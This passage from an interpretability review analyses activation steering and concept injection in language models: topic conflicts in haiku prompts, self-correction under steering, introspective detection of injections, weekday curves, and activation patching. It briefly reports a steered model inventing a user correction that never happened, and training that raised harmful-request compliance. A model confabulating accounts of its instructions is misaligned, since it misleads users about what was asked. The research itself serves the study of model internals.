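With the warnings, most haikus were about both topics, and very few returned fully to the requested one. The sample is too small to show whether one warning works better than another.

A control helps show how strong the injection was. Ou replaced the injection with a plain-text request for the other topic and kept the warning that named the original topic. One model then followed the warning in six of eight cases. Ou concludes that the injection is stronger than a warning that can override a plain request, and that it changes what the model believes it was asked to do.

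Simply adding the effects together could produce the same ranking. In the table below, a plain request for a quark haiku gives that topic a lead of 2 in log-odds, and a warning that names another topic subtracts 3. The full injection adds 11 and the original request subtracts 3, which leaves a lead of 8.

| Source of the quark topic | Quark haikus without a warning | Quark haikus with a warning |
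|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 88% | 27% |
| Full injection | over 99.9% | 99% |
| Half-strength injection | 92% | 38% |

The warning has the same weight in every row, but it has almost no visible effect when the injection is at full strength. If the injection were at half strength, the warning would usually restore the requested topic.

Ou ran the main injection at only one strength, so the experiment cannot show whether the injected topic suppresses the requested one or outweighs it. The 99% figure is compatible with a weighted sum, selection of the strongest signal, or a mixture that heavily favours the injection.

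Bigelow and colleagues show how much the winner can depend on the chosen strengths. Their formula gives the number of prompt examples, N*, that exactly balances a given amount of steering:

N* = [−(am + b) / γ]^(1/(1−κ))

With b = −1, γ = 0.5 and κ = 0.5, 16 examples balance a steering contribution (am) of −1, and 64 balance a contribution of −3. A researcher who used 32 examples would conclude that the prompt usually wins in the first case and steering in the second. In experiments, the predicted and observed balance points had a correlation of 0.97.

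Ou varied the strength of a standard contrastive vector, but the vector did not reproduce the effect. At low strengths the model kept to the requested topic, and at strengths high enough to change the topic, its text collapsed into repetition. Across all eight topic pairs, 26 of 32 settings ended this way, and none gave a coherent haiku on the injected topic.

This suggests that the kind of injection matters as well as its strength. But the contrastive vector also remained active while the model was writing, which may have broken the text. Ou also added this vector at several layers at once, at four strengths for every topic pair, and got no coherent haiku on the injected topic. The model might still switch topic and stay coherent in a narrow range between the strengths tested.

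### What happened to the requested topic

The requested topic still affected the models' internal processing. In Ou's experiments, one model's attention to the word for the requested topic was two to three times as high when another topic was injected. Blocking this attention during injection made no difference, as two models still wrote about the injected topic every time. Without an injection, blocking it kept them from ever writing about the requested topic.

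Ou concludes that the model reads the requested topic but the injected topic overrides it at a later stage. The requested topic may instead have lowered the injected topic's log-odds throughout, but by too little to change the answer. In the example above, removing the original request would raise the injected topic's lead from 8 to 11, but its probability would be above 99.9% either way. To distinguish these explanations, you would need to measure the log-odds directly or repeat the test with a weaker injection.

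In 83 of the 90 samples where a warned model's quotation mentioned the requested topic, its haiku did not follow that topic. With the same prompt and injection, the signal that appears stronger can therefore depend on whether the researcher asks for a quotation or a poem.

Further tests used injected instructions, such as one to write only in French. A vague challenge in the next message did not change the model's behaviour, but a correction that stated the actual request did. Ou shows only one example of each case, but these examples suggest that enough later text can override even a dominant injection.

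### Models that returned to the prompt

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, found that a model can sometimes get back on topic while steering continues. They asked five models 38 practical questions, such as how to calculate a probability, while steering them towards an unrelated topic at every word. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B began describing body positions, said it had made a mistake, and then explained probability.

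The steering directions came from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's activations into many features, of which only a few are active at once. McKenzie and colleagues adjusted the steering strength for each feature so that the model's first attempt at an answer scored about 30 out of 100 on average. Another language model did the scoring and split each answer into attempts wherever the text explicitly started over.

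Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 answers, and its last attempt scored higher than its first in 3.8%. The other four models, all smaller, improved after a restart in less than 1% of answers. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart. Steering Llama-3.3-70B with directions taken from Wikipedia articles gave a similar rate of improvement after a restart, 3.6%, so the effect did not depend on sparse autoencoder features.

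McKenzie and colleagues tested ten steering strengths and found that successful restarts were most common at intermediate strengths, peaking slightly below the one used in the main experiment. With weaker steering, the model had little to correct, and with stronger steering, its text became too repetitive for it to recover. The peak was only 1.0% because this test used the same strength for every feature, which was too strong for some and too weak for others.

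#### The 26 features

To find features involved in recovery, McKenzie and colleagues paired each question with either its own answer or an answer to a different question. They selected 26 features whose activity differed between the matched and mismatched pairs. Setting these features to zero during steering reduced the share of answers with a restart by 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5%. Successful restarts fell from 3.8% to 2.8%. The average score of the first attempt barely changed, so removing the features did not simply weaken the steering.

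Removing random features that were active equally often and strongly did not reduce restarts. This is good evidence that something about the 26 features contributes to recovery, although most restarts still happened without them.

The function of the features is less clear. Of the 26, 18 were more active for mismatched answers and eight for matching ones, and many seemed to relate to things like formatting or transitions. On 20 new questions, removing either group lowered the rate of successful restarts, which would be surprising if only the first group detected off-topic text. But this test was small. Removing all 26 features lowered the rate from 5.0% to 3.8%, a difference of about three answers out of roughly 240.

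#### Whether the model resists or rereads

A steered model might restart its answer because it detects the disturbance in its activations, or only because it notices that the text it has written is off-topic. McKenzie and colleagues tested this by giving an unsteered copy of the model the beginning of an off-topic answer. The unsteered copy restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of its restarts improved the answer. On the same questions, the steered model restarted in only 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of its restarts improved the answer.

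Reading the text is therefore enough to cause a restart, and steering seems to make restarts less common and less successful. This weakens the case that the model detects the injection itself.

The researchers put more weight on what happens after a restart. They compared how well the steered model stayed on topic in three conditions and scored only the continuation:

- With no earlier text to build on, it scored 8.7.
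- After a passage of on-topic text of matched length, it scored 30.4.
- After its own restart, it scored 54.5.

They conclude that on-topic text explains about half of the improvement after a restart and that something else, perhaps an internal mechanism, explains the rest. However, they count a restart as an episode only if it improved the answer. If the 447 episodes in this test were chosen that way, the third condition includes only successes, while the others include whatever the model wrote. A fairer test would generate many new continuations from the point just after each restart, with steering still on, and score them all.

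Instructing Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic had a much larger effect than removing the features. Restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7%, and successful restarts from 3.8% to 14.8%. The model tried to correct itself more often, but about half of its restarts succeeded with or without the instruction. Training a smaller model on examples of self-correction also failed to raise the share of restarts that succeeded.

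### Does detecting an injection help?

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, told Claude models that researchers might inject a "thought" and asked the models whether they detected one. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the concept on about 20% of trials. It reported none in 100 trials without an injection. It usually did not report weak injections, and very strong ones took over its answer, so detection worked mainly at intermediate strengths.

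A model may detect that something is wrong without identifying what it is. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found this in large open models, whose wrong guesses about the injected content tended to be common words for concrete things. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that detecting an injection and identifying its content rely on largely separate mechanisms. A model that detects only that its state is unusual has little information about which influence to remove.

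A model may also fail to report an injection it has internally registered. In Gemma 3 27B, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* removed the direction associated with refusing requests, and detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into an earlier part of a conversation, then removed the injection before asking a Qwen model whether it had detected one. The probability of a "yes" was 0.3%, but rose to 39.9%, with a false alarm rate of 0.8%, when the prompt included a document about how such detection could work. Even without the document, signs of the injection were visible in the model's later layers but faded just before the output.

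#### Training models to detect steering

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) tested more directly whether detection leads to resistance. They trained seven models to report injected concepts. On concepts not in the training data, the best model's detection rate rose from 7.9% to 95.5%, and it named the right concept 71.2% of the time. None of the models gave false alarms on the clean test prompts.

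They then asked five of the models factual questions while steering them towards a particular wrong answer. After training, all five gave the targeted wrong answer more often, by 4 to 25 percentage points. The largest increase was in Gemma 2 9B, from 14.1% to 39.6%.

This is good evidence that a model can detect an injection without resisting it. The models had learned to report injections, but their training did not reward them for correcting the effects. In Gemma, the injected signal gradually turned towards a shared "detection" direction in later layers. Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest that the model can use this direction for its report without removing the injection's influence on its answer.

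The evidence that detection makes models easier to steer is weaker. Strong steering often made the untrained models incoherent, and incoherent text does not count as the targeted wrong answer. At the highest strength, 55% of the untrained Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent, while trained models stayed fluent. If steering made 60% of coherent answers wrong in both versions, the untrained model would give the wrong answer 27% of the time, because only 45% of its answers are coherent, and a fully fluent trained model would give it 60% of the time. The trained model would look much easier to steer, even though the vector had the same effect on both models' coherent answers.

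A second test measured how often Qwen 2.5 32B complied with harmful requests. Without steering, the untrained model complied with 1% and the trained one with 23%. With the strongest steering, the rates rose to 19% and 55%. In log-odds, steering moved the untrained model by about 3.1 and the trained one by 1.4. The untrained figure is rough because 1% is a single response, and the vector came from the untrained model, so it may have suited the trained one less well. Still, most of the gap between the models under the strongest steering seems to come from the difference that existed without steering.

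Training also had other harmful effects. For example, Gemma's accuracy on a set of school maths problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. A useful control would be to train the same models on an unrelated task for the same length of time. If they became just as easy to steer, detection would not be the cause.

#### When the injection changes the reference

An injected concept can also make a model less likely to recognise that something is wrong. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", at the start of Claude's answer and asked whether Claude had meant to write it. Claude normally said that it was an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activity before the word, Claude accepted the word as intentional. A control that injected a random word instead suggests that the content of the injection matters, not only the disturbance it causes.

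The inserted word conflicted with the model's earlier activity, and the injection removed that conflict. This helps explain why a model might defend an injected topic. If the model checks its answer against internal activity that already contains the injection, the answer will seem correct.

Ou gives a similar explanation for why the haiku models did not recognise the change. After a warning, their visible reasoning often mentioned two topics but then settled on the injected one. In one model, 29% of the reasoning texts produced after a warning contained a made-up explanation involving the user, such as a correction the user had never made.

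In another experiment, Lindsey injected a concept while a model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to repeat the sentence or to name the "thought". All the models did both better than chance. Lindsey's injection added a second thing to report, while Ou's changed the model's account of its own request. Ou argues that this change leaves no clean reference for comparison. That is plausible, but Ou also used smaller models and only one injection strength, so the difference in results could have another cause.

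Text can also interfere with detection. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa told their trained Gemma model that they were injecting a different concept from the real one, it still named the real one in 89% of cases. When they instead told it that the whole conversation was about another concept, it detected the injected concept correctly in 70% of cases, and in 84% with a much stronger injection. The errors with this second prompt seem to have been missed injections, since the model did not name the wrong concept. A stronger injection can therefore be easier for the model to report, even though it is also more likely to control the answer.

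### Blending, alternation and recovery

A model writes one token at a time, so the prompt and the injected signal can influence a single answer in different ways. In a blend, both shape the same sentence. When Lindsey injected the concept of an ocean, Claude denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The sentence reports an undisturbed state, which fits the question, but describes it using the injected concept.

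In alternation, the answer moves back and forth between topics. In recovery, it starts on the injected topic and then returns to the requested one. The table shows four-sentence answers, with each sentence scored from 0 to 100 for relevance to the prompt.

| Pattern | Sentence scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Blend | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 50 |
| Alternation | 100, 0, 100, 0 | 50 |
| Recovery | 0, 0, 100, 100 | 50 |
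| Different answers follow different topics | Half are 100 throughout and half are 0 throughout | 50 |

An average over the whole answer makes all four look the same. McKenzie and colleagues saw a version of this problem in their first-attempt scores. They aimed for an average of 30, but most attempts were either mostly on-topic or completely derailed. If the on-topic attempts score 90 and the derailed ones score 5, an average of 30 means that 29% of attempts stayed on topic, not that the typical answer was a weak compromise.

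The patterns can also occur together. In the probability example, the model recovered after the restart, and its score rose from 0 to 75, but the new explanation still contained an irrelevant reference to a law of optics. A separate judge, designed to detect gradual recovery without an explicit restart, gave high scores to answers that had never gone off-topic and to some that stayed slightly contaminated throughout. The answers it rated highest averaged 8.2 out of 10 from the judge but only 3.3 from a human. It was therefore not used for the main results, so the reported 3.8% leaves out any silent recoveries.

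Ou's "both" label has a similar limitation, because it does not separate haikus that combine the two topics in a line from those that give each topic its own line. Ou interprets these haikus as the result of a competition that neither topic fully won. But the model might include both because it treats both as topics the user mentioned. Asking for both topics in the prompt, with no injection, would show how often the model writes such haikus in response to an ordinary request.

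The model's own words can also make a close conflict look one-sided. Suppose the signals are perfectly balanced at the start, so the first sentence is equally likely to follow either topic, and each later sentence keeps the previous topic 90% of the time. Then 73% of four-sentence answers will stay on one topic throughout. Ou's reasoning models wrote at length about the injected topic before composing the haiku, so their early words may have strengthened its advantage. The probabilities at the point where the reasoning first names a topic would better measure the original balance.

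Researchers can distinguish blending, alternation and recovery by scoring each sentence for both the requested topic and the injected one. In a blend, sentences score high on both. In alternation, the higher score switches back and forth between the topics, and in recovery it shifts from the injected topic to the requested one. Low scores on both are a sign that the text has broken down. Researchers who score only relevance to the requested topic could mistake this breakdown for text about the injected topic.

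## Moving a language model's activations between two known values

Concepts with an order, such as weekdays, ages and letters, are the closest counterpart to directions of motion because they have intermediate values. Tuesday lies midway between Monday and Wednesday, for example, whereas two haiku topics have no agreed midpoint. Researchers can therefore push a model from one known value towards another and check whether it passes through the values in between. A model asked for a day has only seven sensible answers, whereas a monkey answering on a ring could point anywhere, but researchers can read the probability of each of the model's answers, which varies continuously.

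### Seven days on a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that language models represent the days of the week in order around a circle in activation space. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace such shapes to the statistics of text. How often two months appear together, for example, depends only on the time between them. The paper proves that this regularity produces the observed shapes in simpler models that give each word a single vector.

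To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers then moved the activation at the day's name from one day's position on the circle to another's, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the questions. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day.

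They also tried positions that no real day produces, from the centre of the circle out to twice its radius. The angle determined which day Mistral used as the starting day.

This is good evidence that the models use the circle, but it doesn't show that the points between two days mean anything. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) defines a representation manifold as the shape that results when a model maps a continuous concept, such as time, continuously into activation space. The seven day names give only seven points, and anyone can draw a smooth curve through those. The curve is part of the representation only if the model places intermediate times, such as late Monday evening, between the points. Engels and colleagues found a hint of this when "very late on Monday" shifted the activation towards Tuesday and "very early on Monday" shifted it towards Sunday.

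### Averaging vectors and averaging meanings

Suppose h₁ and h₂ are the activations for two days, and u₁ and u₂ are their positions along a curve through all seven. There are two ways to go a fraction t of the way from one day to the other:

- Average the vectors: h = (1 − t)h₁ + th₂.
- Average the positions: h = s((1 − t)u₁ + tu₂), where s converts a position on the curve into an activation.

The first follows a straight line and the second follows the curve. Ordinary steering follows the straight line, because adding half of h₂ − h₁ to h₁ gives the midpoint of h₁ and h₂.

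If the days are equally spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the line between two days that are d days apart is cos(πd/7) from the centre.

| Days | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Monday and Tuesday | Between the two | 0.90 |
| Monday and Wednesday | Tuesday | 0.62 |
| Monday and Thursday | Between Tuesday and Wednesday | 0.22 |

If later layers use only the angle, the straight line from Monday to Wednesday still passes through Tuesday's angle, though the signal is weaker in the middle.

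However, the activations for real days differ in more than two dimensions. Suppose each day also has a component of length b in its own direction, and the model scores each day by taking the dot product of the activation and that day's vector. At the midpoint between Monday and Wednesday, Tuesday scores 0.62, while Monday and Wednesday each score 0.39 + b²/2. Tuesday scores highest there if b = 0, but if b = 1, Monday and Wednesday each score 0.89. In that case Tuesday doesn't score highest anywhere on the line, so the answer jumps from Monday to Wednesday.

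In the earlier transformer example, a middle answer received most of the probability. For that to happen, a middle answer has to exist, and its vector also has to lie close enough to the midpoint of the other two answers' vectors.

With numerical quantities, the two kinds of average can have the same mean but different spreads. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave a small Llama model long lists of random numbers and looked at its predictions for the next number. Some lists had a mean of 300 and others a mean of 700, all with a standard deviation of 100. The activations for different means formed a curve. When the researchers steered along the straight line between the activations for 300 and 700 until the predictions had a mean of 500, the predictions were much too spread out. Steering along the curve kept the spread closer to 100.

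As with the mixtures described earlier, the mean alone would not show the difference. If the model followed each list half the time, the mean would also be 500, but the standard deviation would be 224.

Conflicting evidence in the prompt can also widen the spread of the model's predictions, so a wide spread isn't necessarily a sign of an unnatural activation. When Sarfati and colleagues gave the model lists whose mean switched from 300 to 700 partway through, its predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the spread widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal.

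### Following the curve at layer 28

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared the straight line with the curve in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model 49 questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and saved the activation at the last position of each prompt, at layer 28 of 32. They reduced the activations to their 64 main dimensions and averaged those with the same correct answer, which gave one point for each day. They fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve that passes through every point, and joined its ends to form a loop.

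They fitted a second curve, the behavioural curve, to the model's answers in the same way. Each point on it gives a probability for each of the seven days and one for all other words combined.

The experiment steered between two days by moving the activation through 50 points along a curve and along a straight line, averaging the resulting probabilities over 16 prompts. Probability passed through the neighbouring days in order along the curve, but jumped between days that were not neighbours along the straight line.

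Wurgaft and colleagues found the same contrast for months, letters and ages. In the age questions, the model had to work out Bob's age from Alice's age and how many years older Bob was. Near the middle of some straight paths, the model gave unrelated words a higher combined probability than any single correct type of answer.

They measured how far the steered answers strayed from the behavioural curve with

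D = −ln Σ√(pᵢqᵢ)

where p is the steered set of probabilities and q is the nearest set on the curve. D is zero when the two are identical. The table gives the total for each path, with lower values meaning more natural answers. It also shows how well distances between activations, measured along each path, correlated with distances along the behavioural curve.

| Concept | Total D, straight line | Total D, curve | Correlation, straight line | Correlation, curve |
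|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.71 | 0.999 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.36 | 0.999 |

This is strong evidence that the straight line is a poor route between two answers at this layer, but weaker evidence that the curve represents a continuous quantity. The curve from Monday to Thursday passes exactly through the average activations for Tuesday and Wednesday, so the model should output those days as its activations move along it. Seven separate states would produce the same sequence if an experimenter moved the activations through them in order.

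The results between the seven points are more informative, but the behavioural curve there is also an interpolation. Midway between Monday and Tuesday, the curve smoothly blends the model's average answers for those two days, and the model may never produce that blend without steering. Averaging over 16 prompts could also hide abrupt changes, as averaging over questions could in Bigelow and colleagues' experiment.

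The ages do not fill this gap, because a path of 50 points from 36 to 91 moves more than a year at each step and so barely samples the space between neighbouring ages.

The comparison also slightly favours the curved path. On that path, Wurgaft and colleagues changed only the 64 main dimensions and kept the rest of each prompt's activation. On the straight path, they replaced the whole activation, so some of the unnatural answers there could come from losing information about the prompt. Testing a straight path within the same 64 dimensions would show how much this loss matters.

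A second experiment partly avoids this problem. Wurgaft and colleagues started with a straight path and adjusted it until the model's answers followed the behavioural curve, while keeping the rest of each prompt's activation. The adjusted path was closer than the straight one to the curve through the activations. On a measure where 1 is a perfect match, it scored 0.77 for weekdays and 0.47 for ages, while the straight path scored 0.42 and 0.24. But the target answers included the intermediate days, so the path had to pass through activations that produce those days.

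Their best example of a meaningful midpoint comes from a different kind of network, which predicts video frames of a car on a hill. The car's position is continuous, and they fitted the curve to activations from positions along the whole track. The network produced a blurred or ambiguously placed car at the midpoint of a straight line between two activations, but a car at an intermediate position at the midpoint of the curve.

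### How a gradual push can cause a jump

Later layers can also cause jumps when a model is steered. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". They replaced the last word's activation after the first layer with a mixture of the two prompts' activations, moving from one to the other in 50 steps.

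For pairs like this, the output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions. When the two endings had similar meanings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate, which suggests both activations lay in the same stable region.

The test was repeated on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts. The jumps became sharper in larger models and as training progressed, while untrained models changed almost evenly. Several other model families showed similar results, but Gemma did not.

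Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, studied how these flat parts arise in GPT-2 Large. The ends became flatter and the jump sharper as the number of layers between the intervention and the measurement increased. Holding constant the output of the MLP blocks, which process each token position separately, removed the effect. Doing the same for the attention blocks, which carry information between positions, made little difference.

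The effect also persisted in a version of the model without the usual rescaling of activations. So this kind of jump doesn't require rescaling, which played a part in the earlier example of addition that looks like a switch.

Suppose the activation has moved a fraction x of the way from one value to the other, and every layer changes x to 3x² − 2x³. Each layer then moves x slightly towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, and these small changes accumulate across layers.

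| Injected position | After 1 layer | After 3 layers | After 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 40% | 35% | 20% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 65% | 80% | 99.8% |
| 75% | 84% | 99% | over 99.9% |

After six layers, almost every position gives one of the two original values. The output looks like winner-take-all, although no layer compares two separate signals. The number of layers plays a role similar to that of viewing time in Liu and Wang's network.

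### Seven steps at layer 2

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, looked for stable regions on the weekday circle. They fitted the same kind of curve as Wurgaft and colleagues, but mostly steered at layer 2. In sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", they changed the activation at the day's name and measured the effect at the full stop.

They chose these sentences because questions about days force the model to answer with a day, which might itself make the representation look discrete. The seven day names had a combined next-word probability of 74% in Wurgaft and colleagues' questions and 2% in the new sentences.

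Gupta and colleagues took the difference between a point on the curve and the average activation for the day in the sentence, and added it to the model's activations. The injected position then conflicted with the day in the text. As they moved around the curve at a constant rate, the output changed little near each day and rapidly between days. The output changed more smoothly when they steered at layer 28.

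They also calculated how much a tiny change at layer 2 would alter the activation at layer 28. This sensitivity was lowest at the seven days. The zones of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from the circle, like spokes.

The table shows how many times more sensitive each model was between the days than at them.

| Model | Changes along the circle | Changes in all directions |
|---|---|---|
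| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.71 | 1.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.68 | 1.30 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 1.01 |

The first column mostly repeats the evidence for steps, because if the output changes mainly between days, the model must be more sensitive to movement along the circle there. The second column is a better test of stable regions, because small changes in any direction should have less effect inside one than between days. That difference is modest in Llama and Mistral and almost absent in GPT-2 XL. The evidence for steps is therefore strong, but the evidence that each day sits in its own stable region is weaker.

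Gupta and colleagues tested whether the steps appear only because the model has seven words for days. They removed the 14 tokens for day names, with and without a leading space, from the output and recalculated the probabilities. The effect shrank considerably, but the seven peaks remained. Random sets of other tokens also showed the pattern, and the tokens that followed it most closely were no more similar to the day names than random tokens.

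This control shows that day names in the output don't fully explain the steps, but it can't rule out an effect of day names in the input. At layer 2, the activation at "Monday" probably still mainly identifies the input word, and no English word means "halfway between Monday and Tuesday". So seven steps at this position would not be surprising even if the model represented time continuously elsewhere.

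### Looking for something between the days

Gupta and colleagues therefore also searched for inputs that would naturally put an activation between two days. The most obvious candidate was the time of day, since Engels and colleagues had found that it shifts the activation.

The test sentences, such as "It was 9 pm on Monday", covered 22 different hours. Later times moved the activation towards the next day, but by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. If the circle represented time evenly and each day's average stood for noon, a time near midnight should shift the activation by about 26°. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts similar in size to those caused by the hours, and 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the circle.

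In the steering test, Llama continued sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway towards the next or previous day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A push of the same size along a direction based on the difference between late and early times moved the prediction 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier. This is strong evidence that Llama represents time of day in these sentences without using the circle.

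The other candidate was uncertainty about the day. Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", with five levels of preference between the two days. They measured the layer 28 activation at the full stop.

The activations stayed near one of the two days' spokes instead of moving around the circle from one day to the other. They moved towards the centre as the preference between the days became more even. For days two apart, their average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the circle's radius. When the sentence favoured the other day, 76% to 95% of the activations were near that day's spoke.

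Both signals come from the text, and the outcome resembles winner-take-all with a weaker response. The researchers analysed the two groups of activations separately to avoid mistaking a mixture of two distinct groups for activations that each blend both values. The result held for five other ways of expressing uncertainty, although the groups overlapped too much to separate clearly for neighbouring days.

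Wurgaft and colleagues found that when they asked a larger Llama model about longer intervals, it became less certain and its activations formed a series of separate circles. In both studies, uncertainty changed a property of the activations other than their position around the circle.

The last search used 32,799 short excerpts from web pages, each ending with a day of the week. The activations for any one day were widely scattered, and many seemed to lie between days. To find out why, Gupta and colleagues replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six, then subtracted the average of the seven activations from each one. The scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius, leaving seven distinct groups. The surrounding text had mostly shifted the activations for all seven days together, without rotating them towards neighbouring days.

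This is good evidence that context rarely moves a day's name around the circle. But every excerpt ended in a day's name, so the search could not find intermediate times that the model represents at other words, such as "midnight" or "overnight".

### How far the two studies conflict

The measurements in the two 2026 studies are largely compatible. Gupta and colleagues repeated their tests with Wurgaft and colleagues' questions and got both results. Steering at the day's name at layer 2 produced steps, and steering at the answer position at layer 28 produced a smooth change. So the difference in prompts does not explain the disagreement.

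The layer probably affects how sharp the jumps are, but this comparison also changes the position and what it represents. In "What day is two days after Monday?", the activation at the day's name represents Monday, while the one at the answer position represents Wednesday. The experimenter cannot use one position for both layers because steering at the day's name worked about 70% of the time up to layer 14 but had stopped working by layer 22, and steering at the answer position did nothing before layer 18. Shinkle and Heimersheim kept the position fixed and still found sharper jumps with more intervening layers, which supports the layer explanation.

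In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers such questions with ordinary addition, which helps explain what happens between the two positions. For "six months after August", the model adds 6 and 8 at layer 18 and later converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February". At the answer position, they could not reliably find a circle until layers 22 to 25, after the model had combined the two inputs.

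The circle that Wurgaft and colleagues report at layer 28 is therefore close to the final answer and seems to play no part in the calculation. With few layers left, a gradual change in the activation produces a gradual change in the probabilities. This would happen even if the model had seven separate states, so the smoothness at layer 28 is weak evidence for a continuous representation.

The addition mechanism also shows how averaging vectors can fail at an intermediate layer. Feucht and colleagues found that the model represents a sum partly by its position in cycles of 2, 5 and 10. Sums of 9 and 21 both lead to September. In the average of their vectors, the cycle of 2 would still indicate an odd number, but the cycle of 10 would indicate a number ending in 0. No odd number ends in 0, so the average of two vectors that represent September may not represent September or any other month.

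Moving activations along a straight line can still be right for some tasks. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) found that a Qwen model represents numbers on a curve but compares them along a single straight direction. The shape of a representation therefore does not determine how later layers use it.

The two studies disagree about what the curve means. Wurgaft and colleagues argue that the curves in the activations and the answers reflect the same underlying structure. Their results support this for the order of the days and for which days are close together. Gupta and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that the spaces between days carry meaning, at least for time of day and uncertainty. They note that weekdays may be unusually likely to look discrete, and they leave continuous concepts such as colour to future work. We can therefore infer little from their results about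 the car's position or the mean of a list of numbers.

A useful test would leave some values out when fitting the curve. Researchers could fit it only to even ages, then check whether moving the activations to the midpoint between 40 and 42 makes the model answer "41". They could repeat this at an early layer, at the position of the age in the question. Success at both the early and late layers would be much better evidence for a continuous representation than a curve fitted to every age. If the model gave the missing ages only at the late layer, the smooth curve would more likely reflect how the model prepares its answer.

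## Activation patching when the original signal survives elsewhere

Activation patching overwrites the original signal at one site, but later layers can usually still read copies of it from elsewhere. The conflict therefore occurs downstream, in components that the experimenter did not modify.

Which copies survive depends on what the experimenter overwrites. Overwriting the residual stream at one position leaves the natural signal at other positions, where later attention layers can read it. Overwriting the output of a single component, such as one attention head, also leaves everything that other components have written to the same residual stream. Only overwriting the residual stream at every position in a layer removes all the copies. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that this produces exactly the output of the prompt that supplied the activations, provided the two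 prompts line up token by token.

The paper's main example uses movie reviews that differ in two words, an adjective and a verb. Patching either word alone at layer 2 of a small Qwen model moved the answer about half as far as patching the whole layer, because the model still used the other word from the original review.

A partial patch can also overshoot. In another model, Pythia-410m, patching both words at layer 14 or 15 moved the answer about 20% further than switching the whole review did. A score of 50% therefore doesn't mean the site holds half of the signal.

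### What half an effect can mean

An average effect of one half can also hide very different results on individual prompts. Suppose an experimenter patches many pairs of landmark prompts like the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum pair described earlier. In each pair, the injected answer's lead (its logit minus the natural answer's logit) is −6 without the patch and +4 when the model reads the other prompt. The patch raises the mean lead to −1, which restores half of the 10-point difference.

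| Effect of the patch | Lead on each prompt | Mean lead | Mean probability of the injected answer | Answers that switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half effect on every prompt | −1 | −1 | 27% | 0% |
| Full effect on half of the prompts | +4 or −6 | −1 | 49% | 50% |

The top row looks like averaging and the bottom row like winner-take-all. The bottom row could also arise without any competition, if the relevant information is at the patched site for some landmarks and elsewhere for others.

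Counting switched answers is not enough to tell the two apart either. If the leads were −4 and +6 instead, a half effect on every prompt would produce a lead of +1 and switch every answer. An experimenter needs to look at the lead on each prompt.

### Later layers that undo or replace a change

Surviving copies of the original signal shaped the design of a well-known early editing experiment in *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins et al., 2022). The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from a list of earlier moves, then trained a classifier to read the state of each square from the model's activations. To test whether the model used this information, they adjusted the activation at the latest move until the classifier reported a different state for one square. If the model did use it, it should then predict the moves legal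 on the altered board.

They expected an edit at a single layer to fail because later layers would draw on the unedited activations from earlier moves, so they repeated the edit in five successive layers. Judged against the altered board, the model's predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edits and 0.12 with them. In one example, the next layer changed the disc back after the initial edit but no longer did so after the later ones.

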